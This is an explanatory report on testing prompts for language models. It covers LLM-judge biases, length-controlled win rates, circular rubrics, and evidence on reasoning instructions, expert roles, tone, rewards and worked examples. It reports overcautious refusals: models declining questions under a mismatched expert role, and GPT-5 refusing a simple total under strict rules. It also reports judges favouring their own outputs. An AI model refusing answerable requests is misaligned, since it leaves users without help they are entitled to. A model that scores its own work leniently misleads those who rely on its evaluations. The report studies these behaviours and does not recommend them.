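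The same judge can also show different amounts of bias in different tests. Claude Haiku 4.5 departed from 50% by only 4.1 pp in those tests. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used a different set of texts, its verdict depended on the order for 908 pairs, and for 794 of them it chose whichever text came second. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) found position bias mostly on close pairs, which may account for part of the difference.

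Newer judges also change some verdicts when the order of the two outputs is swapped. In *mimeo* (2026), a test of skills compiled from experts' published work, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra Pro gave the same verdict after a swap for 54% to 88% of pairs, depending on the experiment and the question. In one of the study's comparisons, two judges found a loss of quality and two others found none.

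The usual remedy is to judge every pair in both orders. *AgentLens* (2026) separates the two effects with simple formulas. If s(A, B) is the first output's lead over the second when A comes first, then

effect = [s(A, B) − s(B, A)] / 2

order residual = [s(A, B) + s(B, A)] / 2

If the prompted output leads by 1.0 when it comes first and by 0.4 when it comes second, its real lead is 0.7 and coming first adds 0.3. When verdicts are only A or B, a pair whose verdict changes with the order counts as half a win for each side. Soumik found that turning such pairs into ties lowered four judges' accuracy by 4 to 11 percentage points on a benchmark where one answer is always clearly better, because it discarded correct verdicts, but counting them as half-wins in a win rate does no such harm on average.

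**Length and layout.** Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between an answer's length and the judge's verdict, below 0.011 for all 21 judges. This is surprisingly low because longer answers are often more complete, so even an ideal judge would show some correlation. They used one template and caution against generalising.

Soumik's controlled pairs give clearer evidence on a few 2024 and 2025 models. In 50 pairs, one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, with no new facts. In another 50, the two answers had the same content but only one used Markdown. The table shows the share of verdicts for the padded or formatted version minus the share against it, so 0 means no bias and 1 means the judge always chose it.

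| Judge | Padded version | Markdown version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |

On a sample of 30 Markdown pairs, two human annotators chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while every model judge except GPT-4o chose it at least 73% of the time. With most of these judges, a style guide that removes unnecessary bullets could lower the score even if readers liked the result. If layout isn't part of the test, converting both outputs to plain text before judging prevents this.

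*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found that models can favor their own outputs when acting as judges. On programming tasks, where a program could verify the criteria, GPT-5 wrongly passed its own failures about 20 times as often as those of unrelated models. On medical conversations, where the criteria were more subjective, it scored itself about 4.6 points out of 100 higher than a panel of models did, after correcting for its general leniency. Using panels of judges reduced the bias but did not remove it.

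Some apparent self-preference is poor judgement on hard questions. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026), Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues replaced a judge's own wrong answer with another model's equally wrong answer and measured how much the preference fell. On average, the judges' uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of what earlier methods had counted as self-preference, though most of the models were older. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), self-preference disappeared in blind tests, but judges gave higher scores to anything labelled as their own work, even when the label was false.

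In a test of a prompt, the same model usually writes both outputs, so most of this bias should cancel out. Some could remain if that model is also the judge, because the bare output is closer to its default style than an output that follows a style guide. Using a judge model from another company is an easy precaution.

### Length-controlled win rates

If a prompt makes outputs longer and the judge favours long outputs, the win rate mixes two effects. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, separate them with a regression. They developed it to compare models, but it works for prompts as well. For task i, the probability that the prompted output wins is

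P(win) = logistic(a + b × tanh(dᵢ / s) + c × hᵢ)

where logistic(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). The number a is the advantage of the prompted condition itself. The difference in length, prompted minus bare, is dᵢ, and s is the standard deviation of these differences. The tanh function flattens out, so each extra word counts for less as the difference grows. The last term allows for tasks of different difficulty, hᵢ. After fitting a, b and c to the judge's verdicts, one sets every dᵢ to 0 and averages the predicted probabilities. The result is an estimate of the win rate if both outputs had been equally long.

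A small invented example leaves out the difficulty term. On 80 tasks the prompted summary is 100 words longer than the bare one, and the judge prefers it on 60 of them. On the other 20 tasks it is 100 words shorter and wins 7 times. The raw win rate is 67%. Because the two length differences are equal and opposite, the length term is some number k in one group and −k in the other:

a + k = ln(60 / 20) = 1.10

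a − k = ln(7 / 13) = −0.62

Adding the equations gives a = 0.24, and logistic(0.24) is 0.56. At equal length, the prompted summary would win about 56% of the time, so most of its apparent lead came from length.

Dubois and colleagues tested length control by adding one line to the request. A GPT-4 model judged the resulting answers from a preview version of GPT-4 against that version's ordinary answers. The raw win rate was 64.3% when the line asked for as much detail as possible and 22.9% when it asked for concise answers. With length control, these became 51.6% and 41.9%. Length control also raised the correlation between the benchmark's ranking of models and one based on people's votes, from 0.94 to 0.98. Arena, which collects those votes, adds other features of style to its own regression in the same way.

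The correction can remove credit that a longer answer deserves. Hu, Song and colleagues, in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that length affects verdicts through the amount of information in an answer, and some readers need that information. The correction can also fail when the two conditions' lengths barely overlap. If the prompted summary had been 100 words longer on all 100 tasks, the data could not have separated a from k, and the estimates would have depended on the fitting method's assumptions. In that case it is better to give both conditions the same length limit and run them again.

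### When the rubric repeats the prompt

A rubric is circular if it rewards outputs for following the guidelines under test. Suppose a team's manual has six rules about layout and wording, and someone writes a ten-item rubric that includes all six. The bare output meets two of the six and three of the other four items, for a score of 50%. The prompted output meets all six and the same three others, for 90%. The gain of 40 percentage points shows that the model followed the manual. Both outputs scored the same on the other four items, and the rubric didn't measure whether readers find the prompted output more useful.

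Programs that grade outputs can have the same fault. *SkillsBench* (2026) tests agents on 87 tasks with and without skills, using scripts that return pass or fail. In *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (2026), Zhang and Long examined its source code and found two tasks whose grading depended on the skill and a third that did not fully define the required result. The average gain from skills was 74.6 percentage points on these three tasks and 18.7 on the whole set. If every task counts equally, removing the three would lower the overall gain only to about 17 points, but in a test with ten tasks, the fault could account for most of the result.

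Scoring can also become circular in a less visible way, when the writer of a rubric has seen the preferred output. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), a model wrote rubrics for judging sections of research papers. According to both judges, the human-written section's lead over a model's text was larger when the rubric-writing model had seen the human-written section. PersonalBench, a test relevant to style guidance, is another example.

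Compliance is worth measuring when a company needs it, as with a legal notice that must appear in every letter. The report should then call it compliance. To measure quality, a team can use several remedies:

- Someone who has not read the guidelines writes the rubric, working from the task and the reader's needs.
- Readers score the outputs without knowing which condition produced them. If the manual prescribes a recognisable layout, the team removes it first where possible.
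- A second measure works differently from the rubric, such as the number of prepared questions that Dana's colleagues can answer from the summary.

If an independent author isn't available, the team can at least measure how much the rubric overlaps with the guidelines. *PaperGym* (2026) has a model mark which rubric items it could infer from the question alone. The same check works for a prompt scaffold. Someone marks each rubric item that the guidelines state or imply, and the team reports the gain on the marked and unmarked items separately.

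An independent rubric can still be poor. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) warns against rubrics that an output can satisfy by adding length, bullets or sections. One of its examples of bad weighting is a decision-memo rubric that gives five points for clear headings and one for recommending the right decision.

### Normalised gain

Normalised gain divides the gain by the room for improvement above the baseline:

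g = (prompted − bare) / (1 − bare)

with both scores as proportions. A rise from 40% to 70% and a rise from 90% to 95% both give g = 0.5, because each removes half of the failures. *SkillsBench* reports this measure next to the plain pass rate. It is useful when baselines differ widely, as in one test in *Learning by Doing* (2026), where models without skills passed between 68.5% and 92.7% of tasks. The weakest could gain up to 31.5 pp and the strongest only 7.3 pp.

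The measure becomes unstable near the top of the scale. If the bare request passes 96 of 100 tasks, two more passes by chance give g = 0.5, and two fewer give g = −0.5. There is also no fixed lower limit on g. A fall from 96% to 88% gives g = −2, and one such result can dominate an average. Errors in the answer key distort g too. If the key is wrong for 5% of tasks, a perfect model would score 95%, so a rise from 90% to 95% removes every real failure but still gives g = 0.5.

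The average gain also depends on whether g is calculated before or after averaging the scores. Suppose a prompt raises one model from 20% to 60% (g = 0.5) and another from 90% to 91% (g = 0.1). The mean of the two gains is 0.30, but the gain calculated from the mean scores, 55% and 75.5%, is 0.46. *SkillsBench* calculates g for each configuration, then averages the results. Anyone who reports g should state which method they used and give the raw scores with and without the prompt, because a company deciding whether a manual is worth its cost needs to know how many more tasks will succeed.

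## Testing roles, tone and instructions to reason

Many prompts contain lines with no information about the task. Suppose the teammate's prompt for Dana's summaries begins: "You are a world-class executive assistant. Think step by step. Please get this right, because my job depends on it." These lines don't describe what Dana needs or explain what "parked" means, so if they improve the summary, most of the gain must be elicitation. Such lines are easy to test because deleting one leaves the task unchanged.

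### Asking the model to reason

The argument for telling a model to "think step by step" is that each token depends on the tokens before it, so a model that has written down an intermediate result can use it in the next step. The instruction should therefore help a model that would otherwise answer without writing out any reasoning, and do little for one that writes it out anyway.

*ReasonLab* (Preet, Lin and Patel, 2026) tested eight kinds of prompt on ten sets of multiple-choice questions, about 4,300 in all, from subjects such as medicine, physics and industrial sensors. The same program read the answers to every prompt, and each model answered each question once. Eight models, from the Llama, Mistral and Granite families, ran without built-in reasoning, and four, two sizes each of GPT-OSS and Qwen3, ran with it. The table gives accuracy with the direct prompt and the change in percentage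 points (pp) with each of the other prompts.

| Prompt | Without built-in reasoning | With built-in reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Direct: give only the answer letter | 48.27% | 70.84% |
| Invent and solve three similar questions first | +4.69 | −0.37 |
| Gather information, make a plan, then solve | +4.61 | −0.51 |
| Think step by step | +4.41 | −0.14 |
| Think step by step as a reliability engineer | +4.25 | −0.50 |
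| Reason inductively, step by step | +3.92 | −0.17 |
| Write a background document first | −1.09 | −2.95 |
| Repeat the question | −1.15 | −0.39 |

In models without built-in reasoning, the five prompts that ask for reasoning each raised scores by about 4 percentage points, and the differences among them were not statistically significant. An elaborate template with three practice questions did hardly better than one sentence. Length alone can't explain the improvement, because lengthening the prompt by repeating the question didn't raise scores. No prompt helped models that already reasoned. The background document lowered their scores, perhaps because, as Preet and colleagues suggest, the model makes the document up and can get it wrong.

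The gain of 4 pp is probably larger than most people would see, because the direct prompt asked for only the answer letter, which discourages written reasoning. An ordinary request leaves the model free to explain its answer. *Prompting Science Report 2* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) found that many recent models reason in steps without being asked, and that asking them to do so made little difference. In models without dedicated reasoning, the request generally raised average performance slightly, mainly if the model did not already work in steps.

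The request also made answers more variable, so models sometimes missed questions they would otherwise have got right. This matters most under a strict pass standard.

For reasoning models, accuracy improved marginally at best, but the answers took longer. Wharton Generative AI Labs, which ran these tests, puts the extra time at 20% to 80% in its *Research and Insights*.

Switching on a model's built-in reasoning can raise its score much more than adding a sentence to the prompt. In the *ReasonLab* tests, it raised GPT-5.4's score from 61.20% to 73.94%, but Claude Sonnet 4's only from 68.11% to 70.22%. Raising the reasoning limit from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens added another 0.48 to 2.10 percentage points across four model families. On average, these used at most a fifth of the larger limit. Preet and colleagues ran these hosted models only with the direct prompt. With reasoning off and only a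 letter allowed as the answer, GPT-5.4 could not write out any working, so a prompt to "think step by step" might have achieved part of the 12.74-point gain.

A scoring mistake can easily distort such comparisons. The prompt with three practice questions makes the model write four answers in the same format, and only the last counts. Accuracy is 52.96%, but scoring the first answer instead would lower it to 22.50%. That error would be more than six times as large as the effect of any prompt that asks for reasoning.

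### Expert roles

A role such as "you are a world-class physicist" is supposed to improve a model's answers by drawing on patterns in its training data. Physicists write more accurately about physics than most people do, so the model should continue text more accurately if the text seems to come from a physicist. This is plausible for a base model, which has to infer what kind of writer it is continuing. It is less plausible for a post-trained model, because developers have already trained it to answer as a competent assistant.

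The fourth report in the Wharton series tested expert roles on six models. The test used nearly 200 PhD-level questions and another 300 of similar difficulty, in science, engineering and law, according to Knowledge at Wharton. The researchers compared a prompt with no role to prompts that cast the model as an expert in the subject, an expert in a different subject, a layperson or a child. Expert roles did not consistently improve accuracy. The few gains were small and limited to particular models, and matching the expertise to the question made little difference.

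Some roles made the results worse. Asking the models to answer as a toddler lowered accuracy in four of the six. When given the wrong kind of expert role, some models declined to answer, citing a lack of expertise, sometimes in more than 10 of 25 attempts. A role could evidently make a model act as if it knew less than it did, but an expert role could not supply facts the model lacked.

The *ReasonLab* results are similar. Adding "as a reliability engineer" to the request to think step by step lowered accuracy by 0.16 percentage points in models without built-in reasoning and by 0.36 points in those with it. This is a weaker test than Wharton's because a reliability engineer is the wrong expert for most of those questions. Accuracy scores don't measure tone, so neither result counts against using roles to set the tone of an answer.

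### Politeness, threats and rewards

People tend to take more care when a request is courteous or something is at stake. If their writing reflects this, a model trained on it might respond to the same cues. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) cites earlier work that reported gains from emotional appeals and promised tips.

Tests of whether polite prompts improve accuracy have had conflicting results. In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) rewrote 50 multiple-choice questions in five tones and gave them to GPT-4o. Accuracy was 80.8% with the very polite versions and 84.8% with the very rude ones, a difference equivalent to two questions. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) compared very rude prompts with neutral and very polite ones on GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout, and the very rude prompts scored lower in 27 of 36 comparisons.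 Few of the differences were statistically significant, and Gemini's accuracy hardly changed with tone.

A later paper that shares Dobariya and Kumar's main title, *Mind Your Tone* (2026), found that Gemini 2.5 Flash did best with a threatening tone, and conjectures that the threat made the model think for longer. Counting reasoning tokens under each tone would test this. A simpler explanation for the conflicting results is that large swings on single questions, like those in the first Wharton report, may not cancel out over only 50 questions.

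Threatening a model or offering it a tip worked no better than being polite to it. In the third report of its series, Wharton Generative AI Labs found that neither threats nor tips significantly improved results on hard benchmarks. Results on some individual questions again changed dramatically, but nothing predicted which questions would benefit from which prompt.

*Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test of rewards on 23 newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It used eight tasks that economists use to measure people's effort, such as adding numbers, solving small Sudoku puzzles and counting the zeros in a grid. Each model attempted each task 20 times with each of five prompts.

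| Prompt | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neutral | 68.5% |
| States that there is no payment | 68.1% |
| Promises $0.50 for each correct answer | 68.6% |
| "You are a human participant", no payment | 68.6% |
| "You are a human participant", $0.50 for each correct answer | 68.6% |

Each average covers 3,680 answers, so the margin of error on the difference between two prompts is at most about 2 percentage points. A larger average effect is therefore unlikely. Some of the published p-values are above 1, which is impossible, but the averages are clear enough without them. Several tasks were too easy to show a gain. For example, every model could add three numbers. Sudoku and counting zeros left plenty of room for improvement, with scores of 25.0% and 27.2% under the neutral prompt. A promise of payment had no consistent effect on individual tasks either.

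The experiment shows only that a promise of money didn't make these models more accurate. Belotti and colleagues explain the result by saying that a model has no effort to adjust, because every request triggers the same fixed process. That explanation goes too far, since a reasoning model can write a longer or shorter chain of reasoning, and any model can write a more or less detailed answer.

### Urging effort in open-ended writing

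Some of the same cues do have an effect in writing tasks, which leave a model more choices than quiz questions do. Zhou and Ackerman gave seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.6 Plus, four kinds of writing task framed as a competition. In one comparison, only one of the two prompts ended by stressing that the competition was important and that the model needed to do well. In another, the prompts differed only in whether they called the model "world-class" or "skilled" at the task.

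Two more comparisons tested promised rewards. The researchers first had each model choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving the lives of people from one country or another, and ranked the outcomes by its choices. They then promised the model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its text won. Three LLM judges compared the texts in both orders without seeing the promises or exhortations in the prompts. The table shows how often the text from the first-named condition won, excluding ties.

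| Comparison | Essays | Grant abstracts | Incident reports | Translations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urged to do well, or not | 84.0% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 61.8% | 76.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" | 74.4% | 60.8% | 55.1% | 54.4% | 61.2% |
| High-ranked or low-ranked outcome | 50.2% | 53.8% | 52.7% | 47.9% | 51.2% |
| Harmful outcome, or none | 40.8% | 29.9% | 46.9% | 44.4% | 40.5% |

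Promising the model an outcome it had ranked highly, even saving 1,000 lives, made no detectable difference to its writing. Promising a harmful outcome made the writing worse. Urging the model to do well helped in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, while calling it "world-class" clearly helped in only 10. The prompts with and without "world-class" both gave the model a role, so comparing them doesn't show that a role is better than none.

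It is less certain what the exhortation changed. With it, essays were on average 17 words longer, grant abstracts 14 and incident reports 66, and all three contained more rare words. The judges also tended to prefer the longer text in the comparison of promised outcomes, where the two sides barely differed in average length. Some of the 76.8% may therefore reflect a preference for length and elaborate vocabulary that readers don't share. But 17 words seems too little to explain winning 84% of essay comparisons, and a separate model found deeper arguments in the essays written with the exhortation, though it wasn't told which essays these were. The next step would be to repeat the comparison with human readers and texts of a fixed length.

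An exhortation such as "This is very important" may also work as a vague specification, because it suggests that the requester wants a thorough answer even if it is long. If so, the teammate could get the same benefit more reliably by stating what a thorough summary contains, such as the reason for each decision. A team can test the two versions against each other.

### When the model changes

The *ReasonLab* results fit the prediction that gains from elicitation shrink as models improve, but they come from comparing different kinds of model rather than older and newer versions of the same one. Two other studies tried to compare successive versions.

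The Python experiment by Rudyk and colleagues included two instructions to reason. One asked the model to explain the answer step by step, and the other also asked it to express each step as code. The table shows the change in the share of 195 tasks solved compared with the bare request, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Step by step | Steps as code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | −0.5 pp | −3.1 pp |
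| GPT-4o | −0.9 pp | −1.4 pp |
| Qwen2 7B | −1.2 pp | +0.2 pp |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.5 pp | −0.7 pp |
| Mistral-7B | +3.4 pp | +2.7 pp |
| Mistral-Large | −1.5 pp | −1.7 pp |

Only Mistral-7B clearly gained from being asked to think step by step. The figures for instructions to reason don't support Rudyk and colleagues' conclusion that newer GPT models need prompting techniques less while Qwen models continue to benefit. The request slightly hurt even the older GPT and Qwen models, so there was no earlier benefit to lose or keep, and most of the changes amount to one to three tasks. The drop in the Mistral family looks more like the technique becoming less useful on newer models, but the two models' difference in size could also explain it.

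GPT-4o's scores have fallen since the original experiment by Khojah and colleagues, by an average of 6.5 percentage points across the kinds of prompt that both studies used. That is a larger change than any instruction to reason produced in either direction. The advice to evaluate prompts again for each new model is sound, even though the evidence for a pattern within model families is weak.

In the other study, Khan tested strict rules on grade-school maths and argues that rules which helped GPT-4o became "handcuffs" on GPT-5. This conclusion depends on the baseline. GPT-5 did worse with the rules than with a simple request to think step by step, by a margin that chance would produce less than 1% of the time. But it got 1,238 of 1,317 problems right both with the rules and with the bare question, so adding the rules did no net harm.

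GPT-4o scored only four problems higher with the rules than with the simple request, and a split of four to none would occur by chance one time in eight. One of the four asks for the next term of 2, 3, 5, 8, 12. Khan marks 17 as wrong and 18 as right, but the rule stated in the problem doesn't fit the listed terms, and the differences between them (1, 2, 3, 4) would make the next term 17.

The scoring may also have favoured the rules. Khan's program first searched for the words "Final Answer:", which only the rules required, and took the last number if it found no marked answer. In early trials, always taking the last number misread about 15% of answers. There is also some doubt about the newest model, which the paper lists as a preview version dated October 2024, ten months before GPT-5 came out.

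Individual errors do support Khan's explanation. In one problem, Sarah sells 15 cups of lemonade at $2 each on Monday and 20 cups "at the same price" on Tuesday. With the rules, GPT-5 refused to give a total because "the same price" might have meant the price per cup or Monday's total takings. The ban on common sense probably caused this error. But the rules also included instructions to act as a mathematical reasoning engine, show the arithmetic and label the answer. Khan tested the rules only together, so it's unclear whether deleting the ban alone would have prevented the error.

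### When people change their prompts

A new model can also make longer prompts worthwhile. Jahani, Manning and colleagues, in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, studied this with image generators instead of language models. In the first of two experiments, 1,893 people each tried at least ten times to reproduce a target picture. Some used DALL-E 2 and others the newer DALL-E 3, without knowing which they had. A program scored each image from 0 to 1 for similarity to the target.

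People with DALL-E 3 got closer, by 0.0164 on average, and wrote prompts that were 24% longer. To find out how much of the improvement came from the prompts, the researchers ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts on DALL-E 3. This splits the total gain into two parts:

gain from the model = (old prompts on new model) − (old prompts on old model) = 0.0084

gain from the prompts = (new prompts on new model) − (old prompts on new model) = 0.0079

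About 48% of the gain therefore came from people changing their prompts. This estimate is imprecise, since its p-value of 0.024 implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.001 to 0.015, or 6% to 90% of the total gain. The new prompts gave no detectable benefit on DALL-E 2, so they helped only when the model could make use of the extra detail.

In the second experiment, 1,857 people designed logos from a short description. The newer model again produced better results, according to an LLM judge, but changes to the prompts accounted for only about 7% of the gain, a contribution that was not statistically significant. The difference from the picture-copying task makes sense, because people designing a logo have no fixed target that they could describe more exactly.

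Jahani and colleagues also had GPT-4 rewrite people's prompts before they went to DALL-E 3. In the copying task, this removed 58% of the newer model's advantage, apparently because GPT-4 added details missing from the target picture. In the logo task, it made no significant difference. Automatic rewriting is thus a poor way to update a prompt if the rewriter doesn't know what the user wants.

This may still be compatible with Khan's advice to use simpler prompts on better models. The longer image prompts contained more description of the target, with the same proportion of nouns and adjectives as the shorter ones. They gave the model information it could not have inferred. Khan's rules, by contrast, gave GPT-5 no new facts and restricted how it could use its existing knowledge. A better model may well need fewer instructions on how to reason while making better use of details about the task.

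### Retesting an old prompt

When the model changes, each line of an old prompt needs a new test, and the simplest test is to remove it. Suppose Dana's team wrote this prompt for an older model:

- You are a world-class executive assistant.
- Think step by step.
- Please get this right, because my job depends on it.
- Use only what is stated in the transcript, and do not infer anything.
- "Parked" means cancelled for the year.
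- Dana reads on her phone, so stay under 120 words and put decisions first.

The first three lines are the most likely to be useless on a new model. The fourth resembles Khan's ban on common sense. It may once have stopped a model from inventing decisions, but it could now stop a better model from working out that "the same time next week" means the following Tuesday. The last two state facts about Dana's team and should still help, but the team should check them too, because a line about length may be too strict for a model that already writes briefly.

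The retest can go as follows:

1. Run the old prompt and the minimal complete request on the new model, with the same held-out tasks. If they do equally well, keep the minimal complete request.
2. If the old prompt does better, remove all the lines about roles, tone and reasoning together.
3. Remove the remaining lines one at a time, and test the shortened prompt again after each deletion.
4. Read the new model's outputs for faults that the old one didn't have, and add lines for those.

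The second step removes several lines at once because their separate effects are usually too small to measure. If two prompts lead to different outcomes on 20% of tasks, a team would need over 15,000 tasks to detect a gain of 1 pp reliably. Few teams have that many, so the sensible default when results are unclear is to delete the lines. They add to the cost of every request, and "think step by step" may also slow down every answer.

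Lines that guard against rare but serious errors are an exception. If a prompt tells the model not to include salary details in a summary, and none of the test meetings mentions salaries, removing the line will appear to change nothing. The team should write a few test transcripts that do mention salaries before deciding whether to remove the line.

Published results can't replace this test for someone using a model from late 2026. The newest models in the experiments described here, such as GPT-5.4, came out in the first half of that year, and the comparisons across model versions stop at GPT-5.

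## Testing worked examples

Dana's teammate could add worked examples by pasting in three past transcripts, each followed by the summary Dana received. The summaries show a format (decisions first), a set of labels ("agreed", "open", "parked") and a level of detail. They can also show a method, if each one notes where a later remark changed an earlier decision. If the output improves, the teammate therefore can't tell from that alone which of these helped.

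The model may also copy features that the teammate didn't mean to pass on.

| Feature | What can go wrong | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Length | A long meeting gets a summary as short as the samples | Whether output length still varies with the input |
| Topic | Names or projects from the samples turn up in the output | Names that are not in the new transcript |
| Label frequency | The model overuses "parked" because most sample items have that label | Share of each label, compared with the correct share |
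| Surface phrasing | Every summary opens with the same words | Long word sequences that the output shares with the samples |

The length of worked examples can matter even when the answer is a single number. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that base models generally did better on a maths test when the examples contained longer reasoning. On harder problems, examples could keep the model's own reasoning too short, so its developers gave it none.

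### What the early experiments showed

Wei and colleagues tested chain-of-thought prompting on PaLM, a Google base model with 540 billion weights, using GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. PaLM solved 17.9% of the problems when the prompt contained examples with answers but no working, and 56.9% when eight examples with full working came before each problem. The gain of 39 percentage points therefore measures the effect of the working, not the improvement over a prompt with no examples.

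Further tests on LaMDA, another Google model, showed that the working had to be meaningful and come before the answer to help. LaMDA scored 6.5% when the examples gave only answers and 14.3% when they included working. It scored 6.4% when rows of dots replaced the working, and 6.1% when the working came after the answer.

Eight examples can hardly teach a model arithmetic, so they probably got PaLM to use an ability it already had. On problems that take only one step, PaLM scored 94.1% whether or not the examples showed the working. How people wrote the examples still mattered for some tasks. At keeping track of coin flips, LaMDA scored 99.6% with one person's examples and 71.4% with another's.

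*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the answers in the examples need to be right. The study used six models, including GPT-3, on 26 classification and multiple-choice data sets, usually with 16 examples. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points in nearly all cases.

Random labels are sometimes correct, however, and when there are only two possible labels, about half of them will be. When Min and colleagues made every label wrong, the classification score of the model GPT-J fell by nearly 10 points, although it was still higher than with no examples. Results for individual tasks also differed from the average. On one set of financial texts, random labels alone lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points.

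Other changes often lowered scores more. In three of four set-ups, replacing the sample inputs with unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when models predicted the label from the text. Without the pairing of inputs and labels, models did about as well as with no examples, or worse. Min and colleagues conclude that examples mainly show what the inputs look like, which labels are possible and how to lay out the answer. The model has already learned from training which label suits which input.

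The effect of order also suggests that examples often identify a task rather than teach it, since they contain the same information about the task in any order. Wei and colleagues cite an experiment in which reordering the examples moved GPT-3's accuracy on film reviews from 54.3%, close to chance, to 93.4%. One known cause of order effects is a run of examples with the same label, which biases the model towards that label. Order made little difference to Wei and colleagues' own results on maths problems.

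Reversing every label in the examples is a stricter test of whether models can learn a rule from them. If good reviews are labelled "negative" and bad ones "positive", a model that follows the examples should score below chance against the true labels. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), larger models could do this, but GPT-3 models only fell to chance. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that training models to follow instructions had weakened their ability to follow reversed labels.

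*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) concludes that small models never learn the reversed labels, partly because its "semantic override rate" was exactly zero. But that rate is always zero when there are only two labels, because it counts answers that match both the true label and the reversed one. On two sets of reviews, 51.6% and 52.6% of answers matched the reversed label, so the examples had reduced the models to guessing.

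Newer models can pick up an unfamiliar rule from examples. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), models had to work out positions in a network whose points were named after fruit. The only instruction was to complete the pattern, so the models had to infer the rule from the examples. With 32 examples and its reasoning switched off, GPT-6.1-Terra got more than 80% right.

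These results fit the distinction between recognising a familiar task and learning a new one, so a result on film reviews is weak evidence of how well examples will work for a company's own categories. Because models rely on a label's ordinary meaning, a team that uses "parked" to mean cancelled should define the word as well as show it in examples.

### Why recent results disagree

Three recent papers, whose experiments differed in several ways, reach different conclusions about whether examples help on reasoning tasks. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found that examples did not improve strong models' reasoning. *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that they greatly improved reasoning models' performance. *Absurd World* (Albright, Muktadir and colleagues, 2026) found that they lowered most models' performance.

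| Study | Models | Task | Prompt without examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and others, without built-in reasoning | School and competition maths | Asks for step-by-step reasoning and a boxed answer |
| Ge and colleagues | Seven reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights | School and competition maths | The word "Question", the problem and the word "Answer" |
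| Albright and colleagues | 12 models without built-in reasoning and two with it | Penalty shoot-outs with altered rules | States the rules, asks for reasoning and an answer in curly brackets |

On GSM8K, Cheng and colleagues' prompt without examples beat their prompts with examples once the scoring program read the answer from the box where the prompt asked for it. The program had originally taken the last number in the output as the answer, which made the examples seem to help. The prompt without examples was already a minimal complete request, so it left little for examples to specify.

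Cheng and colleagues then tried several ways of selecting eight examples, such as choosing complex or varied ones. Almost none beat the prompt without examples, and the few improvements were around 0.2 points. Examples written by stronger models, including DeepSeek-R1, worked better than ordinary ones but rarely better than no examples. However, older or very small models, such as Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.2 1B, improved significantly with examples.

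To find out why, the researchers corrupted the examples given to three Qwen2.5 models. They replaced half of the text with "XXX", shuffled the words, or replaced every word. In most cases accuracy hardly fell, and they concluded that strong models tend to ignore examples. But the intact examples had not improved accuracy, so there was no gain for the corruption to remove, which weakens the evidence for that conclusion. Repeating the test on Llama 2 7B, where examples helped, would show whether their content mattered.

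The paper's data also show that examples changed many answers. Llama 3.1 8B got 183 of the 1,319 GSM8K problems wrong without examples and 182 wrong with eight, but only 91 problems were wrong both times. Trivially rewording the prompt can cause similar changes, so this doesn't show that the model used the examples' content.

**A weak baseline.** Ge and colleagues tested seven models. DeepSeek made five of them by training smaller models on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and the other two came from other developers. The table shows accuracy for three of the DeepSeek models. AIME 2024 is a hard school competition with 30 problems.

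| Model | Test | Direct question | Five examples | "Let's think step by step" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-8B | GSM8K | 78.2% | 69.1% | 79.4% |
| R1-8B | AIME 2024 | 36.7% | 23.3% | 3.3% |
| R1-14B | GSM8K | 82.9% | 89.8% | 82.2% |
| R1-14B | AIME 2024 | 6.7% | 33.0% | 13.3% |
| R1-32B | GSM8K | 82.7% | 83.2% | 92.0% |
| R1-32B | AIME 2024 | 10.0% | 43.3% | 13.3% |

When asked the question directly, R1-8B, the smallest of these models, did far better on AIME than the other two, which suggests a fault in the baseline. R1-8B comes from a Llama model, while the other two come from Qwen models. Its prompt used the words "User" and "Assistant", while theirs used "Question" and "Answer". The large gains on AIME with examples came from the two models with poor baselines, while R1-8B lost 13.4 points.

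The settings may also have caused problems, because Ge and colleagues always picked the most likely token, which can make a model repeat itself. With the direct question, R1-32B averaged 414 "reflections", such as "Wait, let me check", per AIME problem. The smallest model, R1-1.5B, averaged 838. Since the limit was 32,768 tokens, that is at least one every 39 tokens or so, which looks more like a loop than useful checking. Five examples cut R1-32B's average to 2.6.

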